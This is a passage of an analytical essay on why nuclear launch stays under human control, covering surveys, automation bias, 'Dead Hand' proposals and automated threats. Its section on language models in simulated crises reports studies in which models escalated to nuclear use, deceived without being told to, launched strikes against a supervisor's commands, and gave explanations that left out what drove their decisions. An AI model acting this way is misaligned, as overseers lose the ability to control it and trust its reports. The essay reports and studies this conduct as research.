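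Vaddi reads Congress's section 1638 as stricter than the posture review and the joint statement with China, because its reference to positive human action in *execution* could mean that every commander who receives delegated authority must also take part. He can imagine an arrangement, decades from now, in which the president approves one strike option and autonomous weapons carry it out without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works that way today. McGuire thinks fully autonomous conventional weapons are probably unavoidable, but said he would accept a ban on nuclear ones for the foreseeable future, partly because they would add so little.

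### What citizens object to

Two former officials are a small sample, and nobody varied the question to see when they would change their minds. Survey experiments vary it by telling randomly assigned groups different things about the same machine and comparing their answers.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 70% of people oppose an automated system when told that it makes more mistakes than a person, and 40% oppose it when told that it makes fewer. The 30-point drop is opposition that depended on reliability. The remaining 40% is an upper limit on principled opposition in the sample, because some of those people will not have believed the claim that the machine makes fewer mistakes.

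The closest experiment to this design concerns autonomous weapons in general, not nuclear launch. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, used a large survey to test three possible grounds for Americans' opposition to "killer robots": the risk of accidents, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and the idea that death by machine violates human dignity. Respondents' attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone they believed the weapons to be compared with human-controlled ones. The survey found limited evidence that concern for dignity drove opposition.

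That result favours the reliability explanation, at least for citizens and for conventional weapons. Michael Horowitz had found similar flexibility in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), which also used survey experiments with Americans. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when people feared that other countries or armed groups would develop them, and people became much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. Respondents considered the weapons' advantages as well as their accuracy. An objection that people drop when the machine becomes useful enough is hardly a fixed principle, although some respondents may have held one and given it up with regret.

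*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They disliked it even when the decision turned out well, which the reliability explanation does not predict. The aversion came partly from a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray tried limiting the machine to advice and presenting it as more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was hard to remove.

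Even this objection is not purely one of principle. A person who believes that a machine cannot *think* expects it to make bad decisions. That is a doubt about reliability, and a good outcome in one story might not remove it. The belief that a machine cannot *feel* is closer to the argument from mercy, that whoever orders millions of deaths should be able to grasp what that means. More accurate sensors would not answer that objection.

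The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked about different things. Performance mattered a great deal when Rosendorf and his colleagues varied the risk that a weapon would make mistakes, but less when Bigman and Gray asked who should make a moral choice. A nuclear launch involves both assessing an attack and making a moral choice about the reply. If citizens carried these attitudes over, they might accept a machine that assessed an attack well and still object to one that ordered the reply. None of these experiments tested that combination, and researchers have only recently begun to study how the public responds to automated nuclear threats.

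The *Atomic Aversion* experiment gives another reason to distrust simple polls. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a possible strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory, and varied how likely conventional weapons were to destroy it compared with nuclear ones. Respondents judged nuclear use largely by its military usefulness. People who might have called nuclear weapons unthinkable in a general question were willing to consider them when conventional weapons were likely to fail.

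The same could happen with automated launch. Nearly everyone will say no if asked whether a computer should be able to start a nuclear war, because the question makes them think of a faulty computer and mentions no possible benefits. An informative survey would ask whether people still objected if the machine had a proven record, the attack was certain, and the president was dead.

### What surveys can show about states

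Even the best survey of this kind would measure only the views of citizens, who did not design the nuclear command system. For much of the Cold War, the American public did not know that commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons, so public opinion of that arrangement cannot have shaped it. The officials who did shape it had seen the warning data and knew the war plans.

Public opinion can also limit what a government dares to change. If most voters would accept an automated system once it outperformed people, an elected leader who proposed one would face less of an outcry than the leaders'-interest explanation assumes. If they would not, the rule of human control might survive even after officials had stopped believing in the reasons for it. Either way, the survey would not explain why officials first adopted the rule, because attitudes to AI in the 2010s and 2020s don't show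 what Truman or Brezhnev thought.

The evidence is also uneven across countries. The experiments on autonomous weapons and nuclear strikes surveyed Americans, while the official texts that appeal most directly to responsibility come from Russia and China, where voters have little say over nuclear policy. An experiment with officers or officials who have worked in nuclear command would be much more useful, especially if it covered several countries, but most governments would have reasons to forbid their staff to take part.

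## What each explanation predicts as AI improves assessment

Few governments will let researchers ask serving officers whether they would trust a better machine. But AI is entering nuclear command, and how governments use it will be evidence of their reasons for keeping humans in control, as long as we know beforehand what each explanation predicts. The predictions below assume that AI becomes much better than officers at assessing an attack and that officials know it. They also assume that officials still act on the reasons that kept people in control in the past, which may not be true.

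AI can offer advice as well as information, so the forecasts need a recommendation stage between assessment and decision, in which software proposes a response or ranks the available responses.

| Stage | If reliability is the reason | If a principle is the reason | If leaders' interest is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | AI enters, and people leave once they no longer improve the result | AI enters, because whoever decides needs the facts | AI enters, under the ruler's control |
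| Recommendation | AI advises once officials have grounds to think its advice is sound | AI may advise if a person can weigh the advice and reject it | AI advises, and the ruler takes the advice he likes |
| Decision | A machine may decide once it makes fewer mistakes than people | A person decides, however accurate the machine | The ruler decides while he lives, and a machine may act after his death |
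| Execution | Machines take over once they are more dependable than crews | Machines may carry out a valid order, unless the principle protects a crew's freedom to refuse | Machines replace crews who might disobey |

### Assessment and recommendation

All three explanations predict that AI will be used in assessment. Officials who worry about errors will want fewer false alarms and missed attacks. Those who believe that a president must decide will want him to have an accurate account of the attack, and a ruler who cares only about power still needs to know whether missiles are coming. The spread of AI through warning centres therefore doesn't favour any one explanation over the others.

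By the 1980s, the Soviet Union was already using a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), officials fed it selected information that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to the scare of 1983, when Soviet forces went on higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Yet in the same decade, if Surikov was right, Soviet generals refused to let a computer launch the missiles.

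The explanations differ over what should happen to the officers who now assess warnings. If reliability is the reason for human control, the officers should stay only while they improve the result. A person who checks a very accurate machine can make matters worse by dismissing a true warning or using up minutes that the president needs. Saltini and Pan point out that operators may trust a system too much, but may also distrust it entirely and hesitate when speed matters. If trials showed that the officers' corrections did more harm than good, an official who cared only about errors would have to remove the officers.

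The principle gives little reason to keep warning officers, because they do not decide on war. A state could replace all of them and still leave the decision to the president. Only the strictest version, which requires someone to judge the particular attack, gives a reason to keep people who can explain the evidence to him. A ruler protecting his power would worry that whoever controls the warning software controls what he believes. He would probably put it under his own staff, and perhaps run a rival system to check it. AI Frontiers describes a Chinese approach to military AI that aims to steer operations from Beijing with machines that follow the leader's orders.

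Recommendations are harder to test than assessments. After an alarm, officials can establish whether missiles were coming, but nobody has fought a large nuclear war, so nobody can say whether a proposed reply would have been the best one. Officials who care about reliability should therefore accept a machine's assessments before they accept its recommendations.

Officials who believe on principle that a human must decide could accept AI advice as long as the leader can refuse it, but the advice may change how he sees the choice. Hill and Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College, cite a hiring experiment by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers judged job applicants to be less human, and less capable of complex thoughts and emotions, when they believed an algorithm had selected the applicants. If lists of targets had a similar effect, a president who chose from a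 machine's options might find it easier to order people's deaths. Hiring is very different from nuclear launch, but the finding bears on the argument from mercy, which assumes that a person in the process will see the victims as people.

AI Frontiers forecasts that political leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. This is easier to believe about choosing a Supreme Court judge, where a president already has opinions, than about a nuclear launch, where he has no opinion of his own on whether a signal over the Arctic is a missile and may have none on which strike option would be the right response.

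### Decision and execution

The two explanations first make conflicting predictions about the decision to launch. If officials kept people in control only because machines made errors, they should hand over the decision once errors become rare enough. They would probably start with retaliation after many nuclear explosions when the leader is dead or out of reach, because the evidence is clearest then and people are least able to act. Launch on warning would follow much later because it would require a very accurate system. First use would come last or never, because sensors cannot determine whether a country should start a nuclear war.

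If humans kept control on principle, better assessment would not change who decides, though what a state could delegate depends on the principle. If it requires that a person decide, a junior officer could launch but a machine could not. If it requires only that the lawful leader decide, a machine could carry out a rule the leader had signed.

A ruler guarding his power would keep the launch decision for himself while he lived. Automating retaliation after his death would take no power from him, and it might deter anyone thinking of killing him. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think a claim to have automated nuclear launch would be more believable from an autocratic regime known to distrust its armed forces.

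At the execution stage, reliability and leaders' interest both favour machines. Software could check the codes in a launch order faster than two officers can, and it would not refuse to carry the order out. Someone who believes in the president's authority has little reason to object to a machine that obeys him. Keeping human crews therefore depends on a belief that somebody should be free to refuse. Shanahan writes that AI must never supplant human judgment in authorising or executing a launch. He may think crews should be free to refuse, or he may fear errors in execution as well as in authorisation.

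### How a machine could decide while a person still approves

A government could keep its promise of human control and still lose most of what it hoped to protect if the person in the loop approved whatever the machine reported. Petrov did not, and the Soviet military reprimanded him for not following protocol, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). The reprimand gave other officers little reason to copy him.

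People often trust automation too much in aviation and medicine, and Miller (2021), in an article about Petrov, explains why better machines could make this problem worse. As a system becomes more reliable, its operators pay less attention to it and are less prepared when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Miller writes that Petrov might not have hesitated if the Soviet warning system had been highly reliable and well tested.

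Miller concludes that the chance of a catastrophic mistake from this cause will be highest with very reliable systems. Each failure of a reliable system may be more likely to end in catastrophe, but such a system also fails less often. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old system reports one false attack a year and officers catch 99 in every 100. One error gets through each century. A new system reports a false attack only once in 50 years, but officers who have never seen it fail catch only half of its errors. One error still gets through each century, so the country is no safer even though false reports are 50 times rarer. If the officers stopped catching errors altogether, one would get through every 50 years, and the country would be less safe than it was with the old system.

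An undergraduate thesis tried to measure this kind of deference in a situation like Petrov's. Its 113 participants each went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first. Some also saw a risk estimate that they believed came from a military AI system. In the last crisis, which was the test, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The launch rate was 31.4% among people whose AI had been dependable until then, 9.1% among those who had seen it fail badly in an earlier crisis, and 8.8% among those who had no AI.

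The difference is about eight people, and two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise. The thesis also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so it cannot show that people defer to machines in particular. People also trust reports from other people, as Brzezinski trusted a colonel's telephone calls in 1979.

If the result holds for professionals, commanders could easily provide part of the remedy by letting officers see the system fail during training. Miller agrees that teams need to learn from mistakes but thinks this is difficult or impossible in early warning, where real attacks do not occur. Simulated attacks are the obvious substitute, but they can cause false alarms, as test software did in November 1979.

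Hill and Gerras think the same thing could happen in fast conventional wars. They expect that officers who must approve a machine's proposals faster than they can think will approve them in batches, defer to the machine or change its settings without permission. A user of Lavender, a system Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

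A president would not face a queue like that. AI Frontiers notes that armed forces plan to use nuclear weapons against large, mostly pre-decided targets, not in the rapid, repeated cycles for which they want AI. Warning officers do face a queue, and in 1979 and 1980 they held almost seven routine conferences a day about sensor signals. Software that cleared nearly all of these would save a lot of work, but it would also remove the practice officers get in telling harmless signals from dangerous ones.

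If officers came to approve everything, the purpose of requiring a person to decide would be defeated even though nobody had broken a rule. The leaders'-interest explanation has trouble here too, because a ruler who refuses to let a machine launch may still give up power unintentionally by ordering whatever its assessment makes seem unavoidable.

### The case for automatic retaliation

Some analysts want to hand the launch decision to AI openly. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have both taught nuclear strategy for the U.S. Air Force, made a much-criticised case for this in 2019, in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*. They argued that a president could lose the chance to decide and send an order, because a hypersonic cruise missile might land six minutes after launch and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with hardly any warning. They suggested that the president might instead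 choose his responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, pick the approved response that fitted it, and direct the launch.

They considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways. It could plan to strike first on intelligence that an attack was coming. Or it could put its own missiles close to its enemies, so that they had as little time to react as Americans did and might agree to arms control. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), their main reservation about the survivable forces was that a country has to suffer a first strike before it can launch a second.

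The two men were less sure about AI than their title suggests. They wrote that it had failed many times and might ease the time pressure only slightly. They also noted that nobody can practise nuclear war over and over, as a computer did to master the board game Go.

Five years later, their War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* set out a more definite design. In peacetime, a newly elected president would work through many possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would assess an attack and show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would launch that option itself. The president might switch to automatic mode in a crisis, after telling the enemy. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

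This proposal does not reject the principle that the lawful leader must decide. Lowther and McGiffin say that their system avoids giving AI decision-making authority, and they are right if a choice made in advance counts as a decision. The weak point is how the system determines which scenario is "closest". Suppose the president has chosen one reply to an attack on missile silos and a harsher one to an attack on cities, and the enemy destroys silos beside a large town. The closest scenario depends on whether he cared about the target or the number of dead, and the software would have to judge that for him.

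Having people step in only when the algorithms disagree also has weaknesses. They would have to judge confusing evidence with little time left and little practice. If every algorithm had learned from the same simulated attacks, they might all agree on a wrong answer.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) argues that the new weapons had not changed much. Russia's Avangard, a glider that rides up on a rocket and then manoeuvres toward its target, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary missile, so it gives leaders more time, though they may not know where it will land. Submarine-launched cruise missiles had already threatened Washington for decades. AI Frontiers argues instead that hypersonic gliders manoeuvre around sensors and cut the time for a decision to single-digit minutes. The two accounts measure different things, since a leader may learn of a launch early but find out very late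 where the weapon is going.

O'Brien's main technical objection was that a crisis would make sensor data unreliable. An enemy has every reason to flood the sensors with false signals before fighting starts and to destroy them once it does, and a machine trained on clean data might handle gaps worse than a person does. He also pointed out that ballistic missile submarines are always at sea and could retaliate later.

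Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics underestimated the danger to communications, since submarines cannot deter an attack if no one can send them orders. He feared that both the peacetime network and its wartime backup could fail before leaders decided what to do. The dispute depends more on whether orders would get through than on how fast the missiles fly. O'Brien suggested ways to deal with a communications failure without a machine, including sealed letters like the British ones, mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

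Lowther also complained that sceptics expect AI to be perfect before it replaces people, while nobody expects perfection of people, who make mistakes from stress, bias and group pressure. He argued that the country has avoided nuclear accidents through layers of safeguards, and that AI would need the same. That is a fair reply to an objection about reliability, but it does not answer O'Brien's other objection, that a computer cannot be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. O'Brien took this from an IBM training document of the 1970s, and concluded that people must decide on the deaths of millions "no matter what comes".

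O'Brien therefore had two sufficient reasons, and better machines would remove only one of them. Lowther did not expect reasons of principle to last. He predicted that rivals unburdened by Western values might force the United States to decide first and detect afterwards, because "fear and self-interest trump morality". If he is right, states would keep a principle only until doing so became dangerous, and vulnerable states would automate first, as the explanation based on survivable forces also implies.

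### Threats that a machine would carry out

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an enemy during a crisis the state itself had started. Schwartz and Horowitz start from the problem that a nuclear-armed enemy may not believe any nuclear threat, because carrying it out would invite ruin. A leader who hands the launch to a machine can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

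An experiment tested this on British citizens and members of parliament. All the participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one form of this threat Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's intervention. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the one under human control.

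| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to defy the threat | Belief that Russia might launch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 12 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
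| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The 2023 text said that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the difference. Its removal may be why the effect on citizens' willingness to defy the threat became uncertain.

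The politicians' answers are harder to interpret. They found the automated threat no more believable but were more willing to give in to it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either idea. The finding comes from 117 people and needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

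The two researchers' 2026 article puts the effects at 9 to 13 points and calls them "meaningful but modest". Stating the nuclear threat openly mattered at least as much as automating it. After the vague warning, 35% of citizens in the 2023 study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not.

In this scenario, a leader automates to frighten NATO, not because the system is accurate. A bad system could serve that purpose, and fear that it might misfire could even make the threat work better. The machine would also respond to a conventional intervention, which would be first use of nuclear weapons, not retaliation. A state that did this would contradict both the principle explanation and the leaders'-interest explanation, because the ruler would have given up the most important decision of his life while he was still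 able to make it.

Schwartz and Horowitz note, though, that a leader could bluff about automating launch to gain the advantage without the risk, since leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control and no state would show an enemy its source code. If people stay in control because it serves leaders' interests, we should expect leaders to announce automatic systems but secretly keep an override. An enemy could not easily tell such a system from a fully automatic one.

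### Language models in simulated crises

An AI that reads radar accurately might still make bad launch decisions. In February 2026, a King's College London study placed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in simulated international crises. According to AI Frontiers, the models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

That alarming figure is a poor basis for a forecast. Nobody dies in a simulation, and its designers decide which actions the models can choose and what consequences follow. A model playing a national leader may also be reproducing what leaders do in fiction and war games. AI Frontiers adds that the simulations assume a leader has already given the decision to a machine or let it guide him.

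Nuclear use was much less common in earlier experiments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models acted as the leaders of different nations and another model worked out the consequences. The leaders' options ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, but violent and nuclear actions were rare. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that they could deceive without being told to, and could even launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Since results range from rare use to 95%, they must depend heavily on the set-up or the generation of model, so we cannot use any of these rates to predict what an AI system would do in a real command centre.

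The undergraduate thesis also ran its final crisis on two language models that are now several generations old. Without the AI risk estimate, neither launched in any of its ten attempts. With an estimate from an apparently dependable system, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten attempts and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 said it launched because the warning data looked dangerous and did not mention the estimate. If newer models did the same, connecting several AI systems would not give officers independent opinions, and a model's explanation of its decision could be convincing but false.

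A machine with launch authority would also have to obey, and the models that Xu and colleagues tested did not always do so. Launch software would be much narrower than a general-purpose language model, but under the reliability explanation it would still have to be obedient as well as avoid false alarms. A ruler who wants machines to replace officers he distrusts should have the same doubt, since the software might disobey him too.

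### Signs that would favour each explanation

Much of what governments are likely to do in the next few years would fit every explanation. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned the use of AI for nuclear decisions. Officials who distrust the machines, officials who believe on principle that humans should decide, and a party leader who wants the decision for himself would all behave that way. A secret project might not appear in published requests. New promises of human control, or tighter rules after an AI failure, would also fit every explanation.

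A government that kept humans in control because warning systems were unreliable should eventually treat human control as one way among others to prevent a mistaken launch. Saltini and Pan give an example of this approach from American nuclear power regulators, who would require a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying a rip-cord or an automatic device. A promise to keep the risk of a mistaken launch below some limit, whether people or machines achieved it, would be good evidence for the reliability explanation. So would a decision to withdraw officers after trials in which software did better without them.

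The best evidence for a principle would be a state refusing automation to its own disadvantage. A state with vulnerable forces might turn down a proven automatic system after its rivals had adopted one. It could also accept the risks of giving the decision-maker a real choice, for example by planning to wait for impact or by protecting crew members who refuse an order. American practice offers little sign of such a commitment. Lowther and McGiffin write that the president does not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and would face the decision without ever having practised it. A country that valued his personal judgment as highly as its officials say would presumably make sure he rehearsed. Presidents may avoid the exercises for the reason Brezhnev apparently did, but in that case their reluctance is stronger than the principle.

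The leaders' interest explanation predicts automation that removes other people while leaving the ruler in charge. He might replace launch crews with machines or approve a system that acts only after his death. If autocracies did this while democracies with similar forces did not, that would support the explanation. If both kinds of government automated whenever their forces or communications became vulnerable, the survivability of their forces would explain more than the type of government.

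Outsiders will struggle to see most of this, but they could read the text of the binding international ban that Schwartz and Horowitz recommend, which each country would also write into its own law. A government that cared only about errors would want the option of using better machines later, so it would probably ask for an expiry date or an exception for systems that pass agreed tests.
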